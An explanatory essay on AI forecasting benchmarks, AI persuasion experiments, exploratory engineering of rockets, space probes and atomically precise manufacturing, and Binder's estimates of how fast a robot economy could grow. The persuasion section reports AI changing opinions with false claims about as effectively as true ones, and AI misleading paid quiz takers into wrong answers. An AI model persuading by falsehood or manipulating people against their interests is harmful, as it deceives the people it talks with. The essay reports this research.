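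Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI systems with its best human forecasters, called Pros. Early in 2026, it asked 173 AI forecasters (bots) questions about events in the following months. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus then combined the ten Pros' answers into one team forecast and the ten best bots' answers into another. On its scale, where zero means the teams were equally accurate, the bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03, which meant the Pros were clearly more accurate.

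The Pros were still slightly ahead, and nine of the ten beat every individual bot. But the difference between the teams could easily be luck. With questions as varied as these, distinguishing a lead of 1.25 points from chance would take roughly 830 of them.

Later results are better for AI. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with the best human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Telling the Future notes that parity here means the difference is too small to detect. A trend line from October 2025 had projected parity for around November 2026. On 5 September 2026, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, which has hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future compares the cup results to exhibition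 matches.

Earlier claims of parity deserve less trust. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own tests and outside research, explains that most of them used questions whose answers were already known, so information about the result could leak into the AI's training data or search results.

None of these tests quite matches the prediction. The Metaculus questions also cover business, technology and sport, including how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Cup entrants compete individually, while Narayanan and Kapoor stress teams. Their allowance for simple tools is also hard to apply now that skilled forecasters use AI themselves. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in one experiment with 991 people, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets forecasts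 by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, and could provide a closer test once enough of the events are decided.

The prediction has held so far, because the bots have matched the Pros but not meaningfully outperformed them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the bots' rapid improvement should now level off close to the Pros' level. If the bots instead pull well ahead on political questions over the next few tournaments, people were not near the limit. The answer may also depend on the type of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI equals or beats top forecasters on standard questions. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still think AI is worse than the best forecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

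### Can AI persuade people better than experts can?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion on a larger scale in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with four experiments covering 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

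All the human persuaders except the random online workers competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Of these, 43 returned for the second experiment after coaching in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control, points | AI's lead over them, points |
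|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from comparing the coached debaters only with the AI in the second experiment. In that comparison, the debaters were 6.0 points behind before coaching, but their own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

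The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

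Participants in the fourth experiment received a £1 bonus and chose whether to donate any of it to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity increased them by less than 7 pence.

These results show that AI can beat trained people at changing opinions by text, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was narrower, about persuading people to act against their own interest. Agreeing with a policy in a survey doesn't require that. They object to an earlier study in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily, and the same objection applies to a £1 donation. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new decision to donate was too small to detect after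 four and a half months.

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites work by Schoenegger and colleagues in which AI out-persuaded people who had a financial incentive to persuade. The persuaders tried to influence quiz takers who were paid for correct answers, so anyone talked into a wrong answer lost money. But the quiz takers who were misled thought they were choosing the right answer, and the human persuaders were online workers without special training.

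The prediction about self-interest therefore remains untested as stated, though the reasoning behind it looks weaker. The AI changed opinions by 50% more than elite debaters did, which could not have happened if irreducible error had kept everyone near the same limit. Narayanan and Kapoor call speed an important human limitation but think it rarely matters outside tasks like chess, yet it accounted for most or all of the AI's lead in these conversations. They also admit that their prediction is imprecise about minor human weaknesses such as limited patience, so they could argue that slow typing should not count. To settle the matter, trained persuaders and AI would have to compete to talk people into something they know is strongly against their own interests, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve the most dangerous versions.

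## How can anyone assess a technology that does not exist yet?

Researchers can test AI at forecasting and persuasion by comparing it with people. They can't test a nanoscale factory or a near-light-speed spacecraft, because nobody has built one, but they can design one on paper and calculate whether it would work. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his books on nanotechnology, calls this exploratory engineering. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, he says that it explores "the timeless implications of known physical law" rather than what people will do at a particular time.

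Exploratory engineers use only well-established physics. They choose the workable design that is easiest to analyse, even if another might be cheaper or faster. They leave wide margins so that the machine would still work if several of their estimates were too optimistic. If their calculations support the design, they conclude that the machine is possible, but they don't predict when it will be built.

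A sound design for an unbuilt machine shows the least that technology could achieve, as an existing example such as the brain does. The design can set a much higher minimum because it may outperform anything that exists, but it is weaker evidence because it may contain a mistake, whereas the brain is known to work. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) add in *Eternity in six hours* that showing that a machine is compatible with known physics is much easier than showing that people could plausibly build it.

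### Tsiolkovsky's rocket

The standard example of success is the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. A rocket moves by throwing mass backwards. If a rocket of mass m throws out a small mass dm at exhaust speed u, conservation of momentum means that it gains a speed dv, where m dv = u dm. Adding up these gains while the mass falls from m₀ to m₁ gives the rocket equation:

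speed gained = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

A rocket must start with 2.7 times its final mass to gain a speed equal to that of its exhaust, 7.4 times to gain twice that speed, and 22,000 times to gain ten times that speed. The choice of fuel therefore matters greatly, because it affects the exhaust speed.

The heat that a fuel releases limits its exhaust speed. Burning hydrogen with oxygen releases about 13 million joules per kilogram of the mixture. If all of that energy went into moving the exhaust, it would leave at 5.2 kilometres per second. Gunpowder releases about 3 million joules per kilogram, which gives 2.4 kilometres per second at most. Real engines produce slower exhaust than these limits, especially simple gunpowder rockets. The table shows how many kilograms a rocket must weigh at the start for each kilogram that reaches the final speed, ignoring air resistance and the speed lost to gravity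 during the climb.

| Fuel | Exhaust speed, km/s | To orbit the Earth (7.9 km/s) | To escape the Earth (11.2 km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen and oxygen, ideal | 5.2 | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| Hydrogen and oxygen, real engine | 4.4 | 6.0 | 13 |
| Gunpowder, ideal | 2.4 | 27 | 106 |
| Gunpowder, simple rocket | 0.8 | 19,000 | 1.2 million |

Everything needed for this calculation was available in 1903. Physicists knew the strength of gravity and the size of the Earth, and chemists had measured the heat of many reactions. Tsiolkovsky could therefore show that a hydrogen rocket would be mostly fuel but not absurdly large, whereas a gunpowder rocket of the usual kind was hopeless. He could not know how engineers would pump the fuel, cool the engine or steer the rocket.

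Denain and Ho point out that the first rocket reached space 41 years later. That rocket burned alcohol, and the one that launched the first satellite in 1957 burned kerosene. Hydrogen engines first worked in space in 1963. Tsiolkovsky was right that liquid fuel could take a rocket to space, but engineers first reached space with different fuels.

Denain and Ho summarise his negative result as showing that solid fuels like gunpowder would not be good enough. In 1961, however, an American Scout rocket put a satellite into orbit using only solid fuel. By then chemists had developed solid fuels much better than gunpowder, and the rocket dropped its empty stages on the way up. One workable design is enough to show that something is possible, but showing that it is impossible means ruling out every design, including those that use materials nobody has invented.

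Denain and Ho's other successful example is the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's 1945 proposal for communications satellites, which came about 19 years early. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator orbits once a day, so it appears to stay fixed in the sky, and three of them can relay signals to nearly the whole world. Clarke got the orbit right but expected crews to live on board.

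### A probe for every reachable galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg use the method on a far larger scale. They ask whether humanity could send self-copying machines to every galaxy it can reach, mainly because this ability would make the absence of visible aliens harder to explain. They make two general assumptions about the next few millennia: people will be able to do anything that nature does, and machines will be able to do any task that can be done. The first assumption allows for AI and self-copying machines, and the second allows for projects of any size.

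Their calculation starts with the payload, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds more of its kind. They assume it weighs 30 grams. It needs a rocket to slow down, and the rocket equation (adjusted for speeds near that of light) gives the mass of the whole probe. The probe needs no fuel to speed up, because a long electromagnetic gun in our solar system launches it.

The gun draws its power from a swarm of solar collectors made from material mined on Mercury. Construction begins with one square kilometre of panels on the planet's surface, which receive about 9 gigawatts of sunlight and convert a third of it into useful power. A tenth of that power is used to launch rock into space. At 9 million joules per kilogram, it lifts about 33 kilograms a second, half of which is usable. In five years, this provides enough material for nearly 700 more square kilometres of panels. Processing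 the material and putting it into orbit takes another five years, after which the new collectors start supplying power too. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of it removed in the last four.

The table shows how long the finished swarm would have to run to launch all the probes, for three kinds of braking rocket.

| Braking rocket | Speed, as a share of light speed | Mass of probe | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 g payload | Launch time, 500 t payload |
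|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

These times allow for spares to replace probes that hit dust on the way. At the two lower speeds, two probes go to each galaxy. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe, so 40 go to each galaxy.

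Armstrong and Sandberg say their least conservative assumption may be that the fission rocket extracts 90% of the energy available from splitting uranium. Current reactor designs could reach a little over 50%. At 50%, the rocket equation makes the probe about 110 times heavier, and the launch takes two days instead of half an hour. A reactor also can't shrink to 30 grams, because a chain reaction in uranium-235 needs most of a kilogram of it even under ideal conditions. If the probe still weighed a kilogram when it stopped, the launch would take about 16 hours at 90% efficiency. None of this changes the conclusion, because the Sun gives off so much energy.

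The 30-gram payload is a weaker assumption. Armstrong and Sandberg base it on an acorn, which weighs as little as a gram and can build an oak that makes more acorns. But an acorn has soil, water and air, and it doesn't have to build solar collectors and a launcher. The engineer Robert Freitas published the only detailed design they cite for a self-copying probe in 1980. Its self-copying part would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to make a copy.

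With that payload, the launch would take up to 11,400 years of the Sun's energy output. This is still very short compared with the age of a galaxy, so the argument about aliens holds. But the calculation does not support Cotra's claim that near-light-speed spacecraft would come a year or two after superhuman AI, because it leaves a margin of thousands of years and assumes from the start that machines can do everything.

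### The argument of *Nanosystems*

Exploratory engineering is most controversial in atomically precise manufacturing, the field for which Drexler developed it. This kind of manufacturing would build objects by guiding reactive molecules to chosen positions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, distinguishes it from "molecular nanotechnology", the idea in Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that tiny mobile assemblers could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. Drexler considers his analysis of the mobile assemblers less certain. According to Open Philanthropy (2015), he applied a stricter standard of proof in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) and covered fewer materials and applications than in *Engines of Creation*.

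Chemists now make things by mixing molecules in a liquid or gas, where the molecules collide at random. *Nanosystems* argues that a machine could instead hold one reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot. This would control where the reaction happened and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecules involved apart.

Heat makes everything at this scale shake, so the machine has to be stiff. An arm of stiffness s at temperature T typically strays from its position by

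√(kT/s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature and a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, this is 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. A stiffer or colder arm would stray less. Drexler therefore favours diamond and similar solids, and he chose gears and bearings because an engineer can predict how they behave.

He suggested a rate of a million placements a second for each device. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a factory that placed them one by one would need 1.4 × 10¹⁶ devices to finish in an hour. One of the arms in *Nanosystems* would contain about four million atoms, so 1.4 × 10¹⁶ of them would weigh roughly a gram if made of carbon. The factory could be very small for its output, but only if earlier machines could mass-produce the arms. *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*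 (Drexler, 2013) describes factory-like systems of this kind, which assemble small parts into larger ones.

### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, argued in 2001 that such machines could never work. He made two objections:

- "Fat fingers": the outcome of a reaction depends on all the atoms nearby, so a machine would have to control many of them at once. Its fingers are themselves made of atoms, and there is no room for enough of them.
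- "Sticky fingers": the atom being moved will bond to the finger that holds it, and the finger will often be unable to let go in the right place.

Drexler and seven colleagues replied that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a surface can hold one still while a single finger brings the other. They accepted that some reactions would have the sticky-finger problem but saw no reason why all should. They also pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins in every living cell by joining amino acids in a programmed order. Because the ribosome has neither problem, neither can be fundamental.

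When Drexler and Smalley debated in print in 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that lives in water can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use instead. Drexler answered that they would position molecules mechanically, and so would need neither enzymes nor a liquid. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would usually give the wrong product.

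Drexler had the stronger argument about whether such machines are possible in principle, because the ribosome already does the kind of programmed assembly that Smalley claimed could not work. The ribosome is much weaker evidence for a factory that makes diamond in a vacuum, which would use different materials and reactions. Smalley's question about the chemistry was fair, and *Nanosystems* could not fully answer it. Steven Edwards, who wrote a book about the field, complained that *Nanosystems* gives the number of atoms in an arm but not which atoms they are or how anyone would join them.

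Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, by the physicist Richard Jones, raises a different doubt, that molecular machines modelled on ordinary gears may not work as planned, especially outside a very cold vacuum. At that scale, surfaces stick together strongly and random thermal motion is violent. Jones also sees a huge gap between present technology and the machines in *Nanosystems*, and notes that their supporters disagree about how to cross it.

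### How much had anyone built by 2023?

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a physicist who simulates nanoscale materials and writes as titotal examines what became of the idea. The article follows the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project led by Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. They wanted to build a machine, perhaps small enough for a desktop, that would turn simple feedstocks such as natural gas into atomically precise products. They planned to demonstrate single reactions on diamond, then build complex structures, then run many tools at once, and finally sell working nanofactories by 2030. The first three steps were due by 2023.

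As far as titotal could tell, all of the project's publications were theoretical. One of them simulated a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool reached the surface and bonded without difficulty. Pulling it away took about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could supply, but it took less energy for the carbon to come away with the tool than to stay behind, which is the "sticky fingers" problem Smalley described. A tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. A later, more detailed simulation found that the germanium tool always worked, which titotal found hard to believe.

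Only one experimental group joined the project. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham and a critic of Drexler's ideas, spent ten months trying to work on diamond and got a few blurred images. Part of the trouble was damage to the tip of his microscope. On silicon, an experimenter can repair the tip by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so he had to move the tip to a metal sample for each repair. He then switched to silicon and flipped atoms there by mechanical force.

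titotal concluded that the field was fairly dead, having failed to put even a few carbon atoms on diamond, and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Anyone who calculated the best tool for diamond without knowing about Moriarty's tips would have missed the problem that stopped the work. Exploratory engineering deals badly with obstacles like this, because they lie on the way to the finished machine and not in its design.

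### The state of the experiments in 2026

Since then the field has revived. Freitas and Merkle now work at CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that has published three papers on building with individual atoms. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) introduced the method. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope maps a surface by moving a sharp tip over it and using a tiny electric current. In the inverted version, tall molecules standing on the surface act as the tips. They map a flat silicon chip above them, and the scientists build on that same chip.

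Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used it to place pairs of carbon atoms. Each tool is a small cage-shaped molecule on three legs. It holds the carbon pair at the top by a bond to a germanium atom, and an iodine atom caps the pair until the scientists need it. They work at 4 kelvin, in this order:

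1. They coat the silicon chip with hydrogen, which makes it unreactive, and remove two hydrogen atoms at the spot where the carbon should go.
2. They take the iodine off the tool and line it up under that spot.
3. They switch off the voltage, so that only mechanical force acts, and bring the two together in steps of 0.05 nanometres until a bond forms.
4. They pull away. The germanium bond breaks, and the carbon pair stays on the silicon.

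In this way Cowie and colleagues drew an X out of nine pairs of carbon atoms. They also added second pairs on top of the first to make chains of four atoms. A single placement succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. Each of the four successive steps that made two neighbouring chains succeeded between 84% and 97% of the time.

In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon, where it worked much less reliably. It left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and otherwise usually pulled out a silicon atom. The pair's bonds to germanium and silicon compete when the tool withdraws, and their calculated strengths differ by only 0.03 electronvolts. They then replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the less extreme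 temperature of 77 kelvin.

Sticky fingers are therefore a real problem, as Smalley said, but chemists can design around them in at least some cases, as Drexler said. Whether the finger let go depended on a single atom in one experiment and on how the surface was prepared in the other. However, all three papers come from the company itself, and the scientists infer what they have made by comparing images with simulations. They have placed carbon on silicon but not on diamond, which Moriarty found difficult.

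A factory is a long way off. The X has 18 atoms, while one of Drexler's arms would have four million. Each placement also uses up a tool molecule that chemists made by ordinary chemistry. At 93% per placement, only about one attempt in 900 would get through 100 placements without a mistake. Blue and colleagues did pick up a stray silicon atom after one failed step, a first small sign that a machine could correct its own errors.

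### Epoch AI's proposal

Drexler and Tsiolkovsky assumed that people would do the engineering. Denain and Ho want researchers to repeat such analyses with AI workers. Researchers would first choose one concretely defined technology, then fix assumptions about the AI systems: how many there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. One suggestion is that each AI can replace a remote worker and needs the computing power of one H100 chip. Researchers would then estimate how long the AI systems would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need. The only public example Denain and Ho can think of is Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build.

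The experiments in Ottawa can illustrate how this could work for atomically precise manufacturing. Suppose the goal is a machine that places a million carbon atoms on silicon, in pairs, with a 99% chance of making no mistake. It would have to make 500,000 placements with a failure rate of at most one in 50 million. The present rate is one in 15, so it would have to fall by a factor of more than three million, unless the machine could find and repair its mistakes.

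The one-gigawatt data centre with 400,000 Rubin chips, each faster than an H100, could run at least 400,000 AI researchers. If a placement took one minute (a figure chosen only for illustration), a single microscope would need 347 days to make one product, however many researchers there were. Even increasing their number to four million would then hardly change the estimate. It would depend mostly on whether they could find a way to run many tools at once, and also on how much of the laboratory work they could replace with simulation.

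Denain and Ho answer three objections. The first is that others have already done this. They reply that most work on the effects of AI uses economic totals such as GDP. A hundredfold rise in GDP would not show whether anyone could build a starship or a new bioweapon.

The second objection is that the future is too uncertain for such work to be useful. Denain and Ho cite Tsiolkovsky and Clarke as counterexamples, but admit that they chose these examples to make their point and that the record might look far worse if it included all the failures. They think the task is easier than ordinary forecasting because it only requires showing a plausible route to a technology, not predicting when it will exist.

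That reply fits exploratory engineering better than it fits their own proposal, whose last step can include estimating how long the work would take. Tsiolkovsky never estimated how many engineers or years it would take to build a moon rocket. The Nanofactory Collaboration did publish a schedule, and missed it. The method's record is hard to judge even on claims about what is possible. Nobody has tried to build Freitas's probe in the 46 years since he designed it, so the fact that it doesn't exist isn't evidence for or against the design.

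The last objection is that nobody can model a mind far beyond our own. Denain and Ho suggest modelling a billion AI systems that only match the best human experts. If those could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. But if the expert-level systems would fail, smarter ones might still succeed, though the analysis would at least show what they would have to do better.

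## How fast could a fully automated industry grow?

The solar power system that Denain and Ho cite comes from a series by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Binder examines how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI systems did all the work, from mining ore to assembling more robots. That growth rate affects how soon the economy could approach the ceilings on chips and energy. He first assumes today's machines and methods, then allows for better technology.

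He calculates the maximum growth rate, which is the fastest an economy could expand if it reinvested all its output. Economists also call it the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who worked out how to compute it.

### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy has only steelworks and machine works, and the same kind of machine runs both. In a steelworks, one machine makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. In a machine works, one machine makes two new machines a year, using 5 tonnes of steel for each. Nothing wears out and labour is free.

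If the economy has 100 machines, half in the steelworks and half in the machine works, the steelworks make 500 tonnes of steel a year. The machine works can use exactly that much, and they turn it into 100 new machines. Any other split produces fewer. With 60 machines in the steelworks, the other 40 can make only 80 new machines, and with 40 in the steelworks, there is only enough steel for 80. The maximum growth rate is therefore 100 new machines a year for every 100 in use, or 1 per year.

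New machines start work as soon as they are finished, so growth compounds within the year:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ growth rate = 0.69 ÷ growth rate

Here the number of machines doubles in 0.69 years, or about eight months.

A single industry can limit how fast the whole economy can grow. Even if steel were free, a machine would need six months to make another machine, so the growth rate could not exceed 2 per year. Binder uses the same reasoning to estimate how fast an energy system could grow.

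Delays also slow growth. If a finished machine takes some time to install, then

growth rate = rate without delay × e^(−growth rate × delay)

A six-month delay cuts the growth rate in this economy from 1 per year to 0.70, so doubling takes nearly a year. The same delay would slow a faster economy proportionally more. If machines were ten times easier to make, the delay would cut the growth rate from 10 per year to 2.65 and lengthen the doubling time from 25 days to 95.

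### The same calculation for the United States

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, whose figures he revised in May 2026, Binder does this calculation with 398 American industries. He uses the government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, covers the electricity, ore and machining behind each dollar's worth of aluminium. Other official data give the buildings and equipment that each industry owns, how fast they wear out and how many hours a week the factories run. For every good, the following must hold:

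output = amount used up in production + replacements for worn-out equipment + growth rate × amount in use as equipment

A computer finds the highest growth rate that satisfies all these equations at once, along with the mix of industries that achieves it.

Binder first treats labour as free and then replaces workers with machines that cost money. He assumes a humanoid robot costs $30,000 to make and does work worth $30 an hour. It runs almost all 8,760 hours of the year and does about $260,000 worth of work, so it pays for itself in six weeks. For the computing, he uses Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain. By that estimate, a server with eight AI chips can do the thinking of about 130 full-time workers. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre.

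The table shows the maximum annual growth rate as Binder adds one complication after another. The middle column assumes that factories run day and night with normal pauses for maintenance, and the last column assumes that they never stop.

| Added in each row | Present working hours | Day and night | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
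| Mines and fuel that need twice the equipment | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder thinks a robot economy would operate somewhere between the last two columns. With delays but no consumption, it would double every 9 to 14 months. The delays are six months on average for buildings and one month for equipment. Builders use materials gradually, so an average delay of six months means construction takes about a year. Most factories now take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

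The last row is the least certain because it depends on how much people choose to consume. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the simpler example of an economy that reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months.

Binder's own revised figures don't support that article's claim that robots and chips could cost ten times as much without significantly affecting growth. If factories work day and night, and before accounting for depletion or delays, a tenfold increase in these costs cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, so doubling takes 18 months instead of 11.

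Energy is a bigger problem for the estimate of one year. The third row, which gives a growth rate of 0.70, is meant to cover the cost of replacing fossil fuels as well as digging deeper mines. When Binder models the replacements directly, using projected prices for 2030, he gets 0.50 for nuclear power and 0.45 for solar power with four hours of battery storage, which he acknowledges is not enough to get through a night. The economy could not put off replacing fossil fuels for long, because building enough equipment for a fourfold expansion would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Binder says in his later article that an economy that gave up fossil fuels at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

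Metals would limit growth much less. After a few doublings, copper and nickel mines would need two or three times as much equipment per tonne because their ores would be poorer, but heavy industry mostly uses steel, and iron ore is plentiful. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

### Better use of known methods

Today's factories are poorly designed for rapid copying. They include offices, canteens and driver's cabs that robots would not need. They also have expensive machines that last for decades, which makes sense when capital grows slowly and workers are costly. After allowing for such differences, Binder estimates that a fully automated industry using only methods that exist or have existed could grow at a rate of at most 1 to 2 per year, doubling every four to eight months.

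Some of the best production methods for fast growth are old. Binder calculated the maximum growth rate for the American economy at several dates since 1947 and found that it had more than halved. Over that period, manufacturers replaced expensive labour with machines, so they needed more equipment for each unit of output. If robots made labour cheap, an old steel mill with many workers and little machinery could be the better choice.

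He is more confident about removing offices than about making equipment cheaper and shorter-lived. How flimsy a machine can be and still work properly is an engineering question that can't be answered with economic statistics.

### Possible and likely

Input-output tables have a good record when the economy stays much the same. The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed them in the 1930s, used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Binder applies them to an economy with a very different mix of industries, in which machinery makes up 17% of output instead of 1% and construction 20% instead of 5%. He assumes that each industry could reach its new size with the same inputs per unit of output.

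The tables also give equipment needs for only about 70 broad groups rather than for each of the 398 industries, so every industry in a group gets the same figure. Averaging could hide a slow step within a group, such as making a rare machine for chip plants.

Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for a period of rapid growth in which robots build more robots and factories. Binder discusses his work in an interview with Forethought, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Vasco Grilo reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum and commented that Binder's analyses show such an explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This is fair, because the calculation assumes that AI can do every job in heavy industry at a known cost and that the owners want to reinvest the output.

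In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepts that full automation may not happen, and says that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that it won't. He argues that competition would bring it about once AI was good enough. A country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them, so he expects someone to allow them. He also argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Neither argument comes from the tables, and the argument from competition is about politics, where the evidence is much weaker than it is for steel.

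### The first doubling

An economy can grow at the maximum rate only once it has the right mix of industries. The American economy now makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow that fast. In a model of the transition, Binder finds that electricity generation would double about four years after full automation and double again two years later. Generation expands slowly because power plants need a lot of equipment and the industry is already large. Machinery and metal production could double within months, because both start out small compared with what a fast-growing economy needs.

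Starting with much less investment delays growth only modestly. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of national output into a fully automated industry that reinvests everything it makes. If the share is 13%, roughly what America now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If the share is 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve years. Investing 1/130 as much adds only about seven years because most of the growth comes from the new industry's own output.

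### Energy payback time

In the electrified economy of Binder's model, generating electricity is the slowest industry to copy itself. Today's large solar farms take about a year to produce as much energy as it took to build them. This period is the energy payback time:

energy payback time = energy needed to build the system ÷ average power it delivers

A system with a payback time of one year can't grow faster than 1 per year, even if everything else it needs is free.

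Binder therefore designed a solar grid meant to reproduce as quickly as possible. He allowed for decades of progress in engineering but not for atomically precise manufacturing. For a grid with overnight storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, he estimates that construction takes 0.90 megajoules of energy for each watt of average output. A watt is one joule per second, so

900,000 joules ÷ 1 joule per second = 900,000 seconds = 10.4 days

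A grid that used all its power to build more of itself would double in 0.69 × 10.4 = 7.2 days. This is shorter than the 10.4-day energy payback time because new panels help to build others before the old ones have generated as much energy as it took to make them.

| Part of the grid | Energy to build, MJ per watt | Payback, days | Payback at the thermodynamic floor, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
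| Cables, converters and power line | 0.572 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Storage | 0.174 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 | 3.4 |

The panel is a thin plastic film that looks more like farm sheeting than a modern solar panel. It contains two half-micrometre layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals. Machines roll the film out on the ground and staple it down. A square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. At a sunny site, it receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight over day and night and converts a quarter of that into electricity. Dust, heat and other losses reduce this output by a fifth, to 40 watts. The film alone therefore generates as much energy as it took to make in about 28 hours. This takes longer in the complete grid, which needs extra panels to make up for losses in storage and transmission.

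Moving the power takes much more energy than collecting it. If the electricity were used next to the panels, a grid with storage would recover the energy used to build it in 4.3 days instead of 10.4.

Binder designs everything to last one year, whereas today's panels last about 25 years, and most of their weight is there to help them survive that long outdoors. Long life matters little in a fast-growing economy. If the grid doubled every 16 days, year-old panels would make up less than a millionth of the total, and replacing them would take almost no effort. If growth later stopped, the owners would have to replace the whole grid every year, which would use about 3% of its output, not counting the factories. They could also switch to sturdier panels.

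### The least energy a material needs

The payback time could fall further if factories used less energy to make each material, but thermodynamics limits this saving. For example, separating aluminium from the oxygen in its ore takes at least 29 megajoules per kilogram of aluminium. This minimum is the Gibbs free energy of the process, which chemists can calculate from published tables. Smelters use roughly 54 megajoules of electricity per kilogram, so a perfect one would save a little under half.

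Binder's figure for aluminium is higher, at 76 megajoules, because the database he uses includes the fuel burned to generate the electricity and the energy used in other steps. This makes the potential savings look larger than they are. The best iron producers are also within a factor of about two of the floor, and that gap has barely changed in decades.

Copper ore often contains sulphur, and burning the sulphur releases more energy than it takes to free the metal, so the theoretical minimum energy for producing copper is below zero. That minimum is no help in estimating actual energy use, because a mine has to crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, which takes a lot of energy.

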